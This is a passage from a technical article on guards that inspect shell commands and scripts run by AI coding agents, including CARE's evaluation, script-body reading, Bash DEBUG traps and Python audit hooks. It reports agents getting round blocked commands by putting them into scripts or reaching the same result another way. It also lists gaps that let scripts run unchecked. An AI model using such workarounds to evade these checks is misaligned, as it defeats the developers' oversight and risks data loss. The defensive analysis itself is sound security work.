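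CARE's false-positive rate in these three tests was between 8.13 and 13.04 per cent, about ten times as high as in the main test. The harmless commands came from a pool in which almost a third looked dangerous, such as one that deletes old temporary files. The pattern rules wrongly refused at most 1.63 per cent of the harmless commands. A team could therefore run them alongside CARE and add few false alarms, though the study didn't measure the combination.

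### Attack commands written by a model

For another test, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-30B prompts that asked for attacks and collected 600 of the commands it wrote. They ran each command in a Docker container, an isolated environment, and counted it as harmful if the guard allowed it and it ran successfully. The percentages in their paper correspond to these numbers:

| Guard | Commands refused | Allowed and ran successfully | Harm rate (%) |
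|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 449 | 74.83 |
| 22 pattern rules | 49 | 436 | 72.67 |
| Static CARE | 324 | 224 | 37.33 |
| CARE with the model | 232 | 315 | 52.50 |

The pattern rules made almost no difference, and static CARE halved the harm. Adding the model made CARE considerably worse in this test, although it had slightly improved CARE in the main test.

The reversal is partly due to the design, because the model can only release commands that static CARE would refuse. In the main test, it improved the result by releasing three harmless commands. Here, every command came from a request for an attack, so releasing one could only increase the harm. The model released 92, and 91 ran successfully.

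This doesn't explain why the model released so many commands even though it was told to refuse when in doubt. Liu and colleagues suggest that it was too lenient because the same model had written the commands. They didn't repeat the test with a different judge, so their explanation is a guess.

Another of their results suggests that shared authorship isn't the whole explanation. In a variation of the main test, they switched off the condition that refuses unclear commands involving protected or secret paths, so the model had to review 88 commands instead of 23. The detection rate fell from 75.91 to 70.00 per cent, so 13 more dangerous commands got through, and the false-positive rate didn't improve. Those commands came from public collections, so the model was not judging its own work. It was given only the command and a few scores, without the user's request, and it seems to have made more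 mistakes as CARE referred more cases to it.

The harm rate is best used to compare guards, as Liu and colleagues do, because a command that succeeds in a container wouldn't necessarily damage a real computer. It also has to be read together with the refusal rate. Granite Guardian had the lowest harm rate, 26.33 per cent, but it refused 71.83 per cent of these commands and more than half of the harmless ones from the pool described above. For an agent that reads untrusted text, static CARE looks like the safer of the two versions, though it causes some extra interruptions.

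### How many refusals are correct

In the main test, 40 per cent of the commands were dangerous. A working agent's commands are mostly harmless, so with the same error rates, a refusal is more likely to be a false alarm in real use than in the test. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about intrusion detection systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. When attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones, so false alarms are the limiting factor.

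Liu and colleagues work through an example with 10,000 commands, of which one per cent are dangerous. For CARE with the model, the result is approximately:

| | Dangerous commands | Harmless commands |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 76 | 90 |
| Allowed | 24 | 9,810 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

CARE refuses 166 commands, and only 76 of these refusals, or 46 per cent, are correct. In the main test the figure was 98 per cent. The guard and its error rates are the same in both cases, and only the mix of commands has changed. In general, if *p* is the share of dangerous commands, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

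```
share of refusals that are correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)
```

The one per cent is illustrative, not measured. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, about 8 per cent of the refusals would be correct. In the original one per cent example, Static CARE would catch the same 76 dangerous commands but wrongly refuse about 180 harmless ones, so 30 per cent of its refusals would be correct.

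The figure of 90 is uncertain because it is based on three errors among 329 harmless commands. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that error rate is about 0.3 to 2.6 per cent, or 30 to 260 wrong refusals. At the 8.13 per cent rate that CARE had on the Exploit-DB test, there would be about 800 wrong refusals.

How much a mistaken refusal matters depends on what happens next. If a person reviews each refusal, frequent mistakes will make them more likely to approve commands carelessly. The agent can often try a different command. Liu and colleagues tested this with 300 harmless tasks, allowing the agent up to five turns for each. The agent completed 65.33 per cent of the tasks without a guard and the same share with CARE, which refused four commands in total. Static CARE refused 16 commands, and the agent completed 64.33 per cent of the tasks. Granite Guardian refused 529, and the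 agent completed 49.33 per cent.

The 24 dangerous commands that CARE allows are the more serious problem, because a single one may be enough to delete a home folder.

### Well formed is not the same as safe

A guard can also use a parser to check whether a command is well formed, meaning that the machine can run it as written. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests a guard that checks the command's syntax with Bash's parser, looks for the program on the machine, and compares the command's options with those in the program's help text.

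The test used 9,930 commands for 482 programs. One fifth were valid, and Althoubi had introduced an error into each of the others. The guard caught 95.8 per cent of the faulty commands and wrongly rejected 10.0 per cent of the valid ones. The first two checks found half of the errors. The check on options found most of the rest but caused all 198 false alarms, each time because the guard had failed to extract a real option from the help text. Althoubi therefore recommends blocking a command only if it fails one of the first two checks, and warning about a suspicious option.

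The 95.8 per cent detection rate of Althoubi's guard isn't directly comparable with CARE's 75.91 per cent, because the two guards are designed to detect different things. `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` has valid syntax, an existing program and real options, so it would pass all three of Althoubi's checks. A command with a misspelled program name would fail, although running it would usually only produce an error message. Althoubi says the guard can't detect valid commands that have harmful effects. The study also offers little evidence on how often agents make the errors the guard does catch, since all 42 commands it collected from a Claude model were valid.

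A well-formed command can still go wrong by accident when it passes through a second shell, as happens when an agent sends it to another machine. The second shell interprets quotation marks and variables again, which can change the command's meaning. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same commands through an extra layer of parsing, and the success rate fell by between 55.4 and 73.2 percentage points, depending on the model. ShellCheck, a program that looks for mistakes in shell scripts, flagged only 34.6 per cent of the commands that failed because of the extra layer, since each command was well formed on its own.

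An agent also cannot rely on an error message afterwards, because the command reported success in 23.4 to 47.0 per cent of the failed runs. Any guard that parses a command only once may likewise approve text that differs from what the second shell runs.

### One command at a time

CARE checks each command separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. Liu and colleagues state that it doesn't cover operations staged over several commands, such as downloading a file, making it executable and then running it. It also doesn't cover gradual data theft, or changes to the environment that make a later command dangerous. Each step still has to pass CARE's check, but may look harmless on its own.

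The `cleanup.sh` accident happens in the same stages, although nobody planned it. For `bash cleanup.sh`, the published tables give a semantic score of 0.60 for starting `bash` and a path score of 0 for a file in the project folder, so the total is 0.18 if no rule matches. Static CARE would refuse the command, along with harmless scripts that the agent starts the same way. The full version would refer the command to the model, which couldn't detect the misspelled variable because it doesn't receive the contents of the script or the settings file.

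## Reading the script body before it starts

A guard that opens `cleanup.sh` before Bash runs it can find the misspelled variable that CARE missed. The idea also applies outside coding agents. *Script Execution Analysis*, an entry in MITRE D3FEND's public catalogue of defensive techniques, describes a patent for software that intercepts a scripting engine's commands and blocks the harmful ones. The patent covers pattern checks on both script files and commands that a person types.

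### The procedure

In outline, a guard that reads script bodies does the following:

```
inspect(command, depth):
    for each program that the command starts:
        if it is not an interpreter:
            judge it by the ordinary rules
        else if depth = limit:
            the verdict is UNKNOWN
        else:
            find the body and copy its bytes
            parse the copy in its own language
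            judge each operation whose target is known
            mark each risky operation with an unknown target UNKNOWN
            inspect nested commands and loaded files at depth + 1
    return the strictest verdict
```

The guard's verdicts, from strictest to most lenient, are REFUSE, UNKNOWN and ALLOW. The guard returns UNKNOWN if it can't find or parse the body, or if the body is too large. A fixed policy turns UNKNOWN into a refusal, a question to the user or permission to run. If the script is allowed to run, the harness should run the copy that the guard inspected, because the file on disk may have changed since then.

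The body can be in several places:

| Where the body is | Example | What the guard has to read |
|---|---|---|
| In the command | `bash -c "rm -rf build"` | The quoted text |
| In a here-document, a block of lines that the shell passes to a program as input | `python3 <<EOF` and the lines after it | Everything up to the closing `EOF` |
| In a script file | `bash cleanup.sh` or `./cleanup.sh` | The file |
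| In a file that the script loads | `source ./settings.env` | That file too |
| In a project file | `npm run build` | The matching entry in `package.json` |
| In piped input | `curl https://example.com/install.sh \| bash` | Output that doesn't exist until the first program runs |

A command doesn't always name the interpreter it will use. `./cleanup.sh` doesn't contain the word `bash`, so the guard has to read the file's first line to identify the language. `npm run build` looks like an ordinary program but runs whatever command the project has stored under the name `build`. *destructive_command_guard 0.5.6*, the documentation of an open-source hook for coding agents, lists ten kinds of file that can contain commands, including Makefiles, Dockerfiles and Terraform configurations.

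The guard needs a parser for each language. In Python, `shutil.rmtree(folder)` deletes a folder and everything in it, and a search for `rm -rf` wouldn't find it. The guard also needs a depth limit, because one script can start another, or even itself.

Individual developers have proposed much the same procedure. In *The AI That Helped Catch Itself*, nightowlcoder sketches a fix for an approval system that trusted every Python command. The new version would find the script's path, read the file and require approval for any write outside the temporary folder. ClawdSecbot's *script execution guard*, a set of instructions for a language model, also has the model compare what the script does with what the user asked for. Neither source includes test results.

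### What the guard finds in `cleanup.sh`

For `bash cleanup.sh`, the guard recognises Bash, looks for the file in the working directory, `/home/dana/project`, and copies it. The parser returns two commands. The first loads `settings.env`, so the guard opens that file one level down and finds a value for `BULID_DIR`. The second forcibly and recursively deletes `"$BUILD_DIR"/*`, but neither file sets `BUILD_DIR`.

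The guard can't determine whether the variable is empty, because Bash inherits variables from the process that starts it and the developer may have set `BUILD_DIR` there. The target is therefore unknown, and Bash will delete the home folder unless the guard refuses commands with unknown targets.

With the correct spelling, the guard would replace the variable with `/home/dana/project/build`, find that this path is inside the project, and allow the script. A guard that read `cleanup.sh` without opening `settings.env` couldn't tell the two cases apart, because the target would be unknown in both.

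The working directory also matters. Suppose the spelling is correct but the agent runs the script by its full path from another folder. Bash then looks for `./settings.env` in that folder, prints an error when it doesn't find it, and by default continues with `BUILD_DIR` empty. A guard that looked for the settings file next to the script would wrongly predict that `BUILD_DIR` is set and allow the deletion.

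Refusing every risky operation with an unknown target would stop many routine scripts. A narrower rule replaces each unknown value with an empty string and judges the result. The guard refuses `"$BUILD_DIR"/*` because it becomes `/*`, but allows `build/"$NAME"` because it becomes `build/`, which is inside the project. This rule catches unset variables but misses variables with a wrong value, such as the reused variable name that made a deletion target Sebastien Guillemot's home directory.

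The refusal message can also include a fix for the script. If the agent writes `"${BUILD_DIR:?}"/*`, Bash stops with an error before running `rm` when the variable is empty or unset.

Runtime Guard's *Documentation* describes a similar rule in a working product, a policy server that gives agents its own file and shell tools. For commands the user selects, the server looks up which workspace files a wildcard matches. It blocks the command if there are too many matches or if it can't safely work out the targets. This check is optional, and the manual describes it for commands sent to the shell tool but doesn't mention the contents of scripts.

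### Destructive Command Guard

Destructive Command Guard began as a Python script by the developer Jeffrey Emanuel and now works with Claude Code, Codex, Copilot CLI and several other agents. It tests an ordinary command against a list of safe patterns and then a list of destructive ones, and allows anything that matches neither. When a command contains code for an interpreter, the guard goes through three more stages:

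1. A set of regular expressions looks for signs of embedded code, such as a here-document or `python -c`. This should take less than 0.1 ms, and most commands go no further.
2. The guard extracts the body. By default, it accepts up to 1 MB, 10,000 lines and ten here-documents per command, and allows 50 ms for the extraction.
3. It parses the body in its own language and compares the syntax tree with its rules, which should take less than 5 ms. One example rule looks for a Python call that passes a command containing `rm -rf` to a shell.

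If the extracted body is shell code, the guard puts each inner command through the whole process again, according to a copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms (2026). If it refuses any of them, it blocks the outer command. Like CARE, the guard distinguishes code from quoted text.

The guard refuses `rm -rf` almost everywhere outside the folders for temporary files, so it can usually decide without the value of a variable. It should refuse `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` if the agent declared it directly, but it would also refuse the same cleanup with the correct folder. The user can add routine cleanups to an allowlist. However, the guard treats a deletion as safe if it targets the folder named by the system's variable for temporary files, so if that variable were empty, the result could be the same accident as in `cleanup.sh`.

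The guard doesn't read script files. Its documentation gives `./deploy.sh` as an example, and `bash cleanup.sh` would go ahead for the same reason. This limitation is common. Rampart, another guard for agents, evaluates the text `python3 script.py` but can't inspect what the script does, according to its *Threat model*. pi-dcg is an extension that connects Destructive Command Guard to the coding agent Pi, and its *Security Policy* lists generated scripts among the things the guard can't inspect. The policy recommends sandboxing "when destructive operations must be prevented rather than merely guarded".

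Destructive Command Guard has a separate command, `dcg scan`, that reads shell scripts and other project files. Teams run it before a commit or as part of their automated tests. That would have been too late for `cleanup.sh`, because the agent ran the script right after writing it. A developer who ran the scan by hand would probably get a warning about the deletion. But the scan skips lines that only assign a value, so it wouldn't find the misspelling.

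The documentation mentions more than 80 unit tests and a longer test script with hundreds of commands. These show whether the rules work on cases the developers thought of. The developers don't report a detection or false-positive rate for commands from real agents, and there seems to be no independent test. The project's speed figures and its "zero false negatives philosophy" are therefore the developers' own claims.

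### Checking when the agent writes the file

A guard can also read the script earlier, when the agent writes it. Runtime Guard does this because its developer found in testing that agents that couldn't run a blocked command often put it in a script and tried to run that. *Do AI Agents Actually Respect Guardrails?*, Runtime Guard's article on the tests, also describes a case where the guard blocked `mv`, which moves files, and the agent instead wrote the file to the new location and deleted the original. The developer concludes that rules should cover outcomes and not only command names. The article gives no counts of sessions or workarounds, and the developer offers a product for the problem.

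Runtime Guard checks scripts with a component called Script Sentinel. Runtime Guard's *ai-runtime-guard* says the component flags dangerous command patterns at write time "in executable context", for example in scripts. That restriction should avoid some false alarms on manuals and notes that only mention a dangerous command. Runtime Guard also lists a Script Sentinel check as the sixth step when an agent runs a command, after the rules on the command itself, so the tool can catch a bad script either when the agent writes it or when the agent runs it.

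Runtime Guard checks only actions that go through its own tools. It doesn't check actions taken through the harness's built-in shell and file tools, so the developer advises users to disable those tools. No independent test of Script Sentinel seems to exist.

The two moments give a guard different information:

| | When the agent writes the file | When a command starts the script |
|---|---|---|
| Text available | The content of the tool call | The file on disk, whoever wrote it |
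| Scripts missed | Downloads, output of other programs, files already in the project | Scripts that another script will create or download |
| Purpose of the file | Often unclear, since it may be documentation or a test | Clear |
| Working directory and related files | May change before the run | Mostly settled |
| After a refusal | The agent can rewrite the file immediately | The agent has to go back to a file it considered finished |

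A write-time check could have found the misspelling in `cleanup.sh` because the agent had already written `settings.env`. If the agent had written the script first, the guard would have had no settings to compare it with at that point, whereas a run-time check works regardless of which file was written first.

Sentinel, another extension for Pi, combines the two. It scans every file the agent writes but never blocks the write. When the agent later runs a script from the same session, Sentinel looks up the scan result. If the scan found a dangerous pattern, Sentinel prompts the user, or blocks the command if no user is available. `rm -rf` is one of its patterns, so `bash cleanup.sh` should trigger a prompt. The correctly spelled version would trigger the same prompt, and the user would have to notice the difference. Sentinel also depends on its record of the session, which wouldn't include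 a script the agent wrote the day before.

Writing a file is usually harmless until something runs it, so wrongly blocking a write interrupts work without preventing damage. Wrongly allowing a write is also less serious if the file is checked again before it runs. It is therefore better to make the final decision at run time and use write-time checks mainly for early warnings.

### KTH's hook for piped downloads

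When a command pipes a download into a shell, the shell runs the script immediately, so there is no file to inspect. *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026) forbids such commands. Monperrus built a hook for Claude Code that saves the declared command in a temporary file and checks it with Semgrep, which searches code by its structure. The Semgrep rule matches any pipeline from `curl` or `wget` to one of ten shells. Because Semgrep compares whole program names, an agent can still pipe a download into `sha256sum`, which the text rule in Prempti would block.

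The hook allows an agent to download a script to a file and then run it. This is the recommended alternative in the hook's refusal message, with an inspection between the two steps. Monperrus acknowledges that the downloaded script is still untrusted code, although a person or the agent can now read it. The hook doesn't require anyone to read it. A published checksum would be a stronger control, but few projects provide one, and it doesn't help if an attacker controls the page it appears on.

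The hook would be more useful alongside a guard that reads script files, because it would force the script body onto disk, where the guard could inspect it.

Monperrus tested the hook on seven commands. The hook blocked five piped downloads and allowed the other two, one that saved a script to a file and one that printed a word. The test confirms that the rule works on the intended examples, but seven commands are far too few to estimate a detection rate, and nobody else appears to have repeated the test.

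### The check-to-use gap

A guard reads the script first and the interpreter reads it later. The interval between the two reads is the *check-to-use gap*, also known as a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It can cause an accident even without an attacker. Suppose the guard has read `cleanup.sh`, and a second agent in the same project edits the file while the guard waits for the user's approval. When the user approves, Bash runs a version that nobody has checked. The gap may last only milliseconds when a program makes the decision, but it can last minutes when a person does.

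The problem is worse when the script comes from a server. Arnica's *Bypassing Cursor Agents Guardrails Through a Script Inspection Design Flaw* reports tests with agents in Cursor, a code editor. The more capable models tried to read an installation script before running it. But the command that ran the script fetched it from the server again, so the script that ran could differ from the one they had read.

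The most direct of the three common remedies is to run a private copy of the script. The guard copies the script to a folder that the agent can't write to, inspects the copy and has the harness run it. For a download, this means fetching the script only once. The method can break scripts that look for other files in their own folder, and the guard also has to copy any files that the script loads. A hook that can only allow or refuse a command can't do this, because it can't change the command to run the copy.

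The guard can also compute a *content hash*, a short value that in practice changes whenever the file changes. It records the hash during inspection, computes it again just before the run, and refuses the command if the two differ. Hashing takes little compute and lets the guard recognise scripts it has already approved. But the interpreter opens the file after the second hash is computed, so the file can still change in the brief time between. Bash also reads a script piece by piece while running it, so a later edit can change commands it hasn't reached yet.

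The third remedy is to run the script from the file that the guard opened. On Unix, a program that opens a file gets a handle that stays attached to that file even if another file takes its name. The guard reads the script through this handle, then passes the handle to the interpreter. This protects against programs that save by replacing the old file with a new one, as many editors do, but not against programs that write into the existing file. On Linux, the guard can solve this by copying the script into a file in memory, sealing it against changes, and then inspecting and running that copy.

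Each remedy covers only the bytes the guard inspected. If `cleanup.sh` loads `settings.env` from the project folder, an edit to the settings can still change which files the script deletes.

### Failing open or closed

A hook that runs before every command has to be fast, so it needs limits on size and time. It also needs a rule for what happens when it reaches them. Destructive Command Guard normally fails open. The README on Ecosyste.ms gives these defaults:

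| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| The guard can't parse the embedded code | Allow with a warning |
| Extracting the code takes too long | Allow with a warning |
| The code exceeds the size limit | Allow after a simpler check |
| The comparison with the rules fails for one here-document | Skip it and check the rest |
| The whole analysis takes more than 200 ms | Allow immediately |

The simpler check searches the text for a few critical patterns, such as `rm -rf` and Python's function for deleting a folder tree. Two settings make the guard block the script if a parsing error or timeout occurs.

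The README justifies the defaults by saying that "a blocked legitimate command is more disruptive than a missed dangerous one". The documentation for version 0.5.6 says nearly the opposite about the guard's rules: a few extra prompts are acceptable and lost work isn't. Which is right depends on how often each error occurs. Among the commands that the guard can't analyse, let *q* be the share that are dangerous. Let *L* be the cost of the damage from one of them and *C* the cost of wrongly stopping a harmless one. Failing closed is cheaper when

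```
q × L > (1 − q) × C
```

Suppose that an unnecessary refusal wastes one minute and losing a home folder destroys 40 hours of work, or 2,400 minutes. Failing closed then loses less time on average if more than about one in 2,400 of these commands is dangerous. The figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the README's argument holds only when dangerous commands are very rare or the guard's refusals are very disruptive. The formula also leaves out the possibility that developers might remove a guard that interrupts them too often, and so lose its protection for every other command too.

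Time limits also make verdicts less predictable than size limits, which give the same result each time. With a time limit, a guard might refuse a script on an idle computer but allow the same script on a busy one because the analysis ran out of time.

Monperrus's hook allows a command only if Semgrep finishes successfully, so if Semgrep is missing, the hook blocks every command and reports the wrong reason. But the hook uses another program, `jq`, to extract the command from its input, and if `jq` is missing, the hook has no text to check and allows every command. A developer can find faults like these by removing each dependency in turn and repeating the tests.

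Some guards fail closed on every error. Glama's *write time policy engine*, for example, blocks a file write if anything in the engine goes wrong. This is safer for the disk, but a fault in the engine would stop the agent from writing any files.

### Why reading can't settle every case

No guard could judge every script correctly, even with unlimited time. This follows from *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under the theorem, no general method can determine from a program's text whether it will behave in a certain way, unless all programs behave that way or none do. Some programs delete a home folder and others don't, so no general method can always determine whether a script will do so.

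To see why, suppose that there were a perfect guard that could always tell whether a script would delete Dana's home folder. Take any program *P* and write a script with two steps:

```
run P where it cannot touch the home folder
delete the home folder
```

The script reaches the second step only if *P* finishes, so we could use the guard's verdict to determine whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every *P*, so the perfect guard can't exist.

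The theorem rules out only a guard that always gives a definite and correct answer. It allows a guard that sometimes returns UNKNOWN, and it doesn't imply that most scripts are hard to judge. An agent's cleanup script is often a short list of commands, and a guard can judge many of these correctly.

A more common problem is that the script body doesn't contain the values the guard needs, such as a folder name that comes from a server. The guard could run the same query in advance, but the server might return a different result when the script runs.

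A script may also start a compiled program, which consists of machine code. If an agent writes a small deletion tool in C and compiles it, the guard can read the C file but has to verify that the program was compiled from that file. For a program that was already on the computer, there may be no source code to read. Analysing machine code is possible but much harder, and a check on shell commands doesn't include it.

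Some code arrives only after the script starts. For example, an installation script may download a package that has its own installation script. The guard can read the first script and detect that it will download something, but it can't read the package's code because that hasn't been downloaded yet. Inspecting code after another program has generated it requires a check inside the interpreter.

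### What a conservative guard can do

A conservative guard allows a script only if it can account for every operation in it. For example, it could require that the script run only programs described in a list, write to or delete only paths inside the project, and not build new commands from text. It would allow the correctly spelled version of `cleanup.sh` and refuse the misspelled one. It would also refuse some harmless scripts, but it would allow a harmful one only if its description of the programs or the disk was wrong.

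To prevent the reported loss of 48,218 files, the guard would have had to check the disk for junctions just before the script ran and account for how the deletion function treats them.

Conservative checks often frustrate programmers, who have to rewrite working code to satisfy them. This is less of a problem with an agent, which can rewrite a short script in seconds. The guard can require a fixed path instead of a variable, or a script without nested shells. But the agent may also get the same result in a way the rules don't cover, as it did when Runtime Guard blocked `mv`. When the guard refuses a script, it should therefore state what form it would accept, and it should inspect the new version from the beginning.

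Some scripts can't meet these conditions. An installer for a large program may contain thousands of lines, start compiled programs and download more code. A conservative guard would return UNKNOWN for nearly all such installers. The developer could then run one in a sandbox, where the verdict matters less.

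## Checking code inside the shell or language runtime

A script may download its commands, decode them or join them from pieces, but it must eventually give the interpreter code it can run. A guard inside the interpreter can read this code, even if the code didn't exist when the script started. The guard may also be able to read the current values of variables. PowerShell, Bash and Python each have a built-in way to do this kind of check.

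### Why Microsoft moved the scan into the interpreter

The Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) is a part of Windows that lets a program send content to the machine's antivirus software and get a verdict before using it. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* explains the problem it addresses. Antivirus scanners searched files for *signatures*, pieces of text known from earlier malware. Malware writers responded by *obfuscating*, or disguising, their scripts, for example by splitting a signature into pieces that the script joined when it ran. Antivirus vendors made their scanners join the pieces, so malware writers encoded the text instead. Vendors added decoders, and malware writers created their own encodings. Vendors then wrote signatures for the disguises themselves, but some disguises look so much like ordinary scripting that a signature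 would cause too many false alarms.

According to text/plain's *Defensive Technology* (2024), a blog post on AMSI, most security software either watches files and processes from the kernel, where it lacks context, or scans downloaded files, where the code is still obfuscated. AMSI lets security software scan the code after the script has deobfuscated it but before the interpreter runs it.

A coding agent seldom has a reason to disguise its code, but its scripts may build commands while they run. A guard that reads only the script file has difficulty checking these commands, just as it does with disguised code.

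### What PowerShell submits

PowerShell uses AMSI for script files, for commands that a person types and for code that a script generates while running, according to Microsoft's *Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI)*. The check has four steps:

1. PowerShell opens an AMSI session. As the security company Red Canary explains, a program does this by loading a Windows library and calling two of its functions.
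2. Before PowerShell runs a *script block*, it submits the text through AMSI. A script block can be a whole script file or a string that a script wants to run as code.
3. The antivirus product registered on the machine examines the text and returns a verdict. This may be Microsoft Defender or another vendor's product.
4. If the verdict is that the text is malicious, PowerShell reports an error and doesn't run the script block.

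If the scanner rejects a script file, none of its lines run, but if it rejects code that a script generates while running, the script's earlier lines have already taken effect.

The scanner may still match patterns. In Microsoft's demonstration, someone enters an encoded script at the command line, so there is no file to scan, and Defender detects it with the standard signature for a test sample. AMSI gave Defender better text, which it searched in the ordinary way. The demonstration used one harmless sample, so it doesn't measure the detection rate for real attacks.

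A PowerShell version of `cleanup.sh` shows what this means for accidents:

```
. .\settings.ps1
Remove-Item "$BuildDir\*" -Recurse -Force
```

If the variable's name is misspelled in the settings file, PowerShell by default substitutes an empty string, and the path becomes `\*`, which matches everything at the top level of the current drive. But PowerShell submits the line to the scanner with the variable's name, not its value, so the scanner receives the same line whether the spelling is right or wrong.

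If the script instead builds the command as a string and runs it with `Invoke-Expression`, PowerShell's command for running text as code, PowerShell also submits the finished string, which contains `\*`. AMSI therefore reveals code that a script assembles, but not necessarily the values that ordinary code will use. Even with the value, a malware scanner would probably allow the deletion, because administrators' scripts often delete folders. To stop such accidents through AMSI, an organisation would need a scanner with rules for detecting them.

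Microsoft Office gives the scanner more information about macros, the small programs inside documents. While a macro runs, Office records its calls to Windows functions, including their parameters, in a buffer that overwrites the oldest entries. When the macro makes a call that Microsoft considers high-risk, Office halts it and sends the record to the scanner through AMSI. If the scanner classifies the behaviour as malicious, Office closes the session. A guard for agents' scripts could use the same design. It would need a verdict only for risky calls and could base that verdict on the preceding calls and their actual values.

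AMSI works only if the interpreter calls it, and Microsoft says AMSI doesn't currently support Python or Perl. In the reported loss of 48,218 files, the agent wrote a Python script on a Windows machine, so the antivirus software would not have received the code through AMSI.

PowerShell can also write the text of each script block it runs to the Windows event log, including code that a script generated. This *script-block logging* doesn't block anything, but after an accident it can show which commands PowerShell ran, even if the script has since deleted itself. By default, PowerShell logs only script blocks that contain certain suspicious terms, so an administrator has to turn on full logging. The log can also contain passwords that someone wrote into a script, so administrators need to restrict access to it.

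### Bash's DEBUG trap

Bash can run a check of the developer's choice before each command in a script, although it doesn't submit code to a scanner. The check runs through the *DEBUG trap*, a feature usually used for debugging. According to GNU, the trap runs before every simple command, every `for`, `case` and `select` command, and the first command in a shell function.

A harness can install the trap without changing the agent's scripts. GNU's *Bash Variables* describes an environment variable, `BASH_ENV`, that names a startup file. When Bash starts in order to run a script, it reads this file first. The file could contain:

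```
check_command() {
    if is_dangerous "$BASH_COMMAND"; then exit 1; fi
}
set -o functrace
trap check_command DEBUG
```

`is_dangerous` stands for the guard's rules, and `exit 1` ends the script. The `functrace` setting extends the trap to functions, nested commands and files that the script loads with `source`.

`BASH_COMMAND` contains the command that Bash is about to run, before expansion. GNU's definition doesn't specify this, but Levit (2023), in *[PATCH] consistent BASH_COMMAND, DEBUG trap, xtrace order*, demonstrates it on a Bash mailing list by printing `BASH_COMMAND` next to Bash's own trace of the same command. The variable contains `i=$i`, while the trace shows `i=0`. Levit adds that for simple commands, Bash sets the variable, runs the `DEBUG` trap and then prints the trace. Benn (2020), in *trap ERR debug stacktrace printing*, also found unexpanded variables when trying to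 log failed commands, and complained that they made the log less useful.

The trap therefore receives the text before expansion, but the check runs inside the same shell, so it can look up the variables. The check has to be a shell function to do this reliably, because a separate program inherits only exported variables, and `cleanup.sh` doesn't export any.

For `bash cleanup.sh`, the sequence is as follows:

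1. Bash reads the startup file and sets the trap.
2. The trap runs with `source ./settings.env`. The check allows it.
3. Bash opens the settings file, and the trap runs with `BULID_DIR=/home/dana/project/build`. Setting a variable is harmless, so the check allows this too.
4. The trap runs with `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`. The check finds a recursive deletion, looks up `BUILD_DIR` and gets an empty string. The target would be `/*`, so the check ends the script.

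`rm` never starts. With the correct spelling, the lookup returns `/home/dana/project/build`, and the check allows the deletion. The check uses the variable's actual value, so it would also give the right answer when the agent runs the script from another folder and Bash can't find the settings. It can check a wrong value as easily as an empty one. If a reused variable name had pointed the deletion at the home folder, as in Sebastien Guillemot's case, the check would have found the home folder's path in the variable.

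The check still can't determine what will be deleted if part of the path comes from a nested command, because Bash hasn't run that command yet when the check runs.

### Skipping a command or ending the script

The example ends the whole script when it finds a dangerous command. Bash can also skip just that command. GNU's *The Shopt Builtin* explains that with the option `extdebug`, Bash skips the next command if the trap returns a non-zero value. This appears less disruptive, but it can cause an accident of its own. Ramey (2017), who maintains Bash, explains that a skipped command counts as successful. Consider a script that makes a backup and then deletes the original:

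```
cp -r data /mnt/backup && rm -rf data
```

The `&&` is there so that Bash deletes the original only if the copy succeeds. But if the guard refuses the copy because `/mnt/backup` is outside the project, Bash skips it, treats it as successful and moves on to the deletion. The guard may allow the deletion because `data` is inside the project, and the only copy is then lost.

Setting the option in a startup file causes another problem, because Bash then also tries to load a debugger profile. If the machine doesn't have one, Bash prints a warning and turns the option off. The trap still runs, but it no longer stops the commands it rejects. Ending the script with `exit` avoids both problems. However, `exit` inside a nested command ends only the nested shell, so the guard also has to check the commands that follow.

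### Which scripts the trap misses

A *subshell* is a copy of the shell that runs part of a script separately. By default, GNU says, a subshell doesn't keep the traps that the script has set. Tracing changes this for most subshells, but other gaps remain:

| What runs | Does the trap check it? |
|---|---|
| Functions, nested commands and commands in parentheses | Only with tracing on |
| Commands in the background | GNU doesn't list them for `extdebug`, so a developer should test this |
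| Another script that the first one starts with `bash` | Yes, if `BASH_ENV` is still set |
| A script that starts with `sh` | No |
| A script for zsh, another common shell | No |
| A Python program | Only the command that starts it |

On some systems `sh` is Bash under another name, but according to GNU, Bash doesn't read the `BASH_ENV` file when it starts under that name. If the agent had declared `sh cleanup.sh`, the guard would not have loaded. zsh also has a DEBUG trap, but Debian's *trap* describes different rules for it, including a setting that makes it run after each command instead of before, so a harness would need a separate guard for zsh.

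The guard also fails open if its startup file is missing, because Bash ignores a `BASH_ENV` path that doesn't exist. If the harness misspells the path, every script runs unchecked without any warning. To detect this, the harness can start each session with a harmless command that the guard should refuse.

The trap runs each time Bash reaches a command, including on every pass through a loop. If the check took 5 ms, a loop that ran one command on each of 10,000 files would take 50 seconds longer. A guard can avoid most of this delay by doing the full check only when the program's name is on a short list of programs that can cause damage.

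### Python's audit hooks

*PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed a similar feature for Python, the *audit hook*, which version 3.8 introduced. It is a function that Python calls when a program is about to do certain things, such as open a file. Dower argues for putting the check inside Python because operating-system monitoring tools can report that something happened but often can't show what led to it. These tools may also watch for a particular program, such as `curl`, and miss a Python script that downloads the same file through Python's own library.

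Each event has a name and a list of arguments. If the hook raises an exception, Python aborts the operation. The hook can also log the event or end the process. A program can add hooks, but Python provides no function for removing them.

Dower's proposal includes these events:

| Event | When Python raises it | What the hook receives |
|---|---|---|
| `compile` | It compiles code, including text that a script has built | The code, where available, and the file's name |
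| `exec` | A script explicitly runs compiled code | The compiled code |
| `import` | A script loads a module | The module's name and search path |
| `open` | A script is about to open a file | The path and whether it will read or write |

Dower leaves the full list to each version's documentation. Current versions also have events for starting other programs (`subprocess.Popen` and `os.system`) and for deleting files and folders (`os.remove` and `shutil.rmtree`).

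A Python version of `cleanup.sh` might look like this:

```
import glob, os, shutil

build_dir = os.environ.get("BUILD_DIR", "")
for path in glob.glob(build_dir + "/*"):
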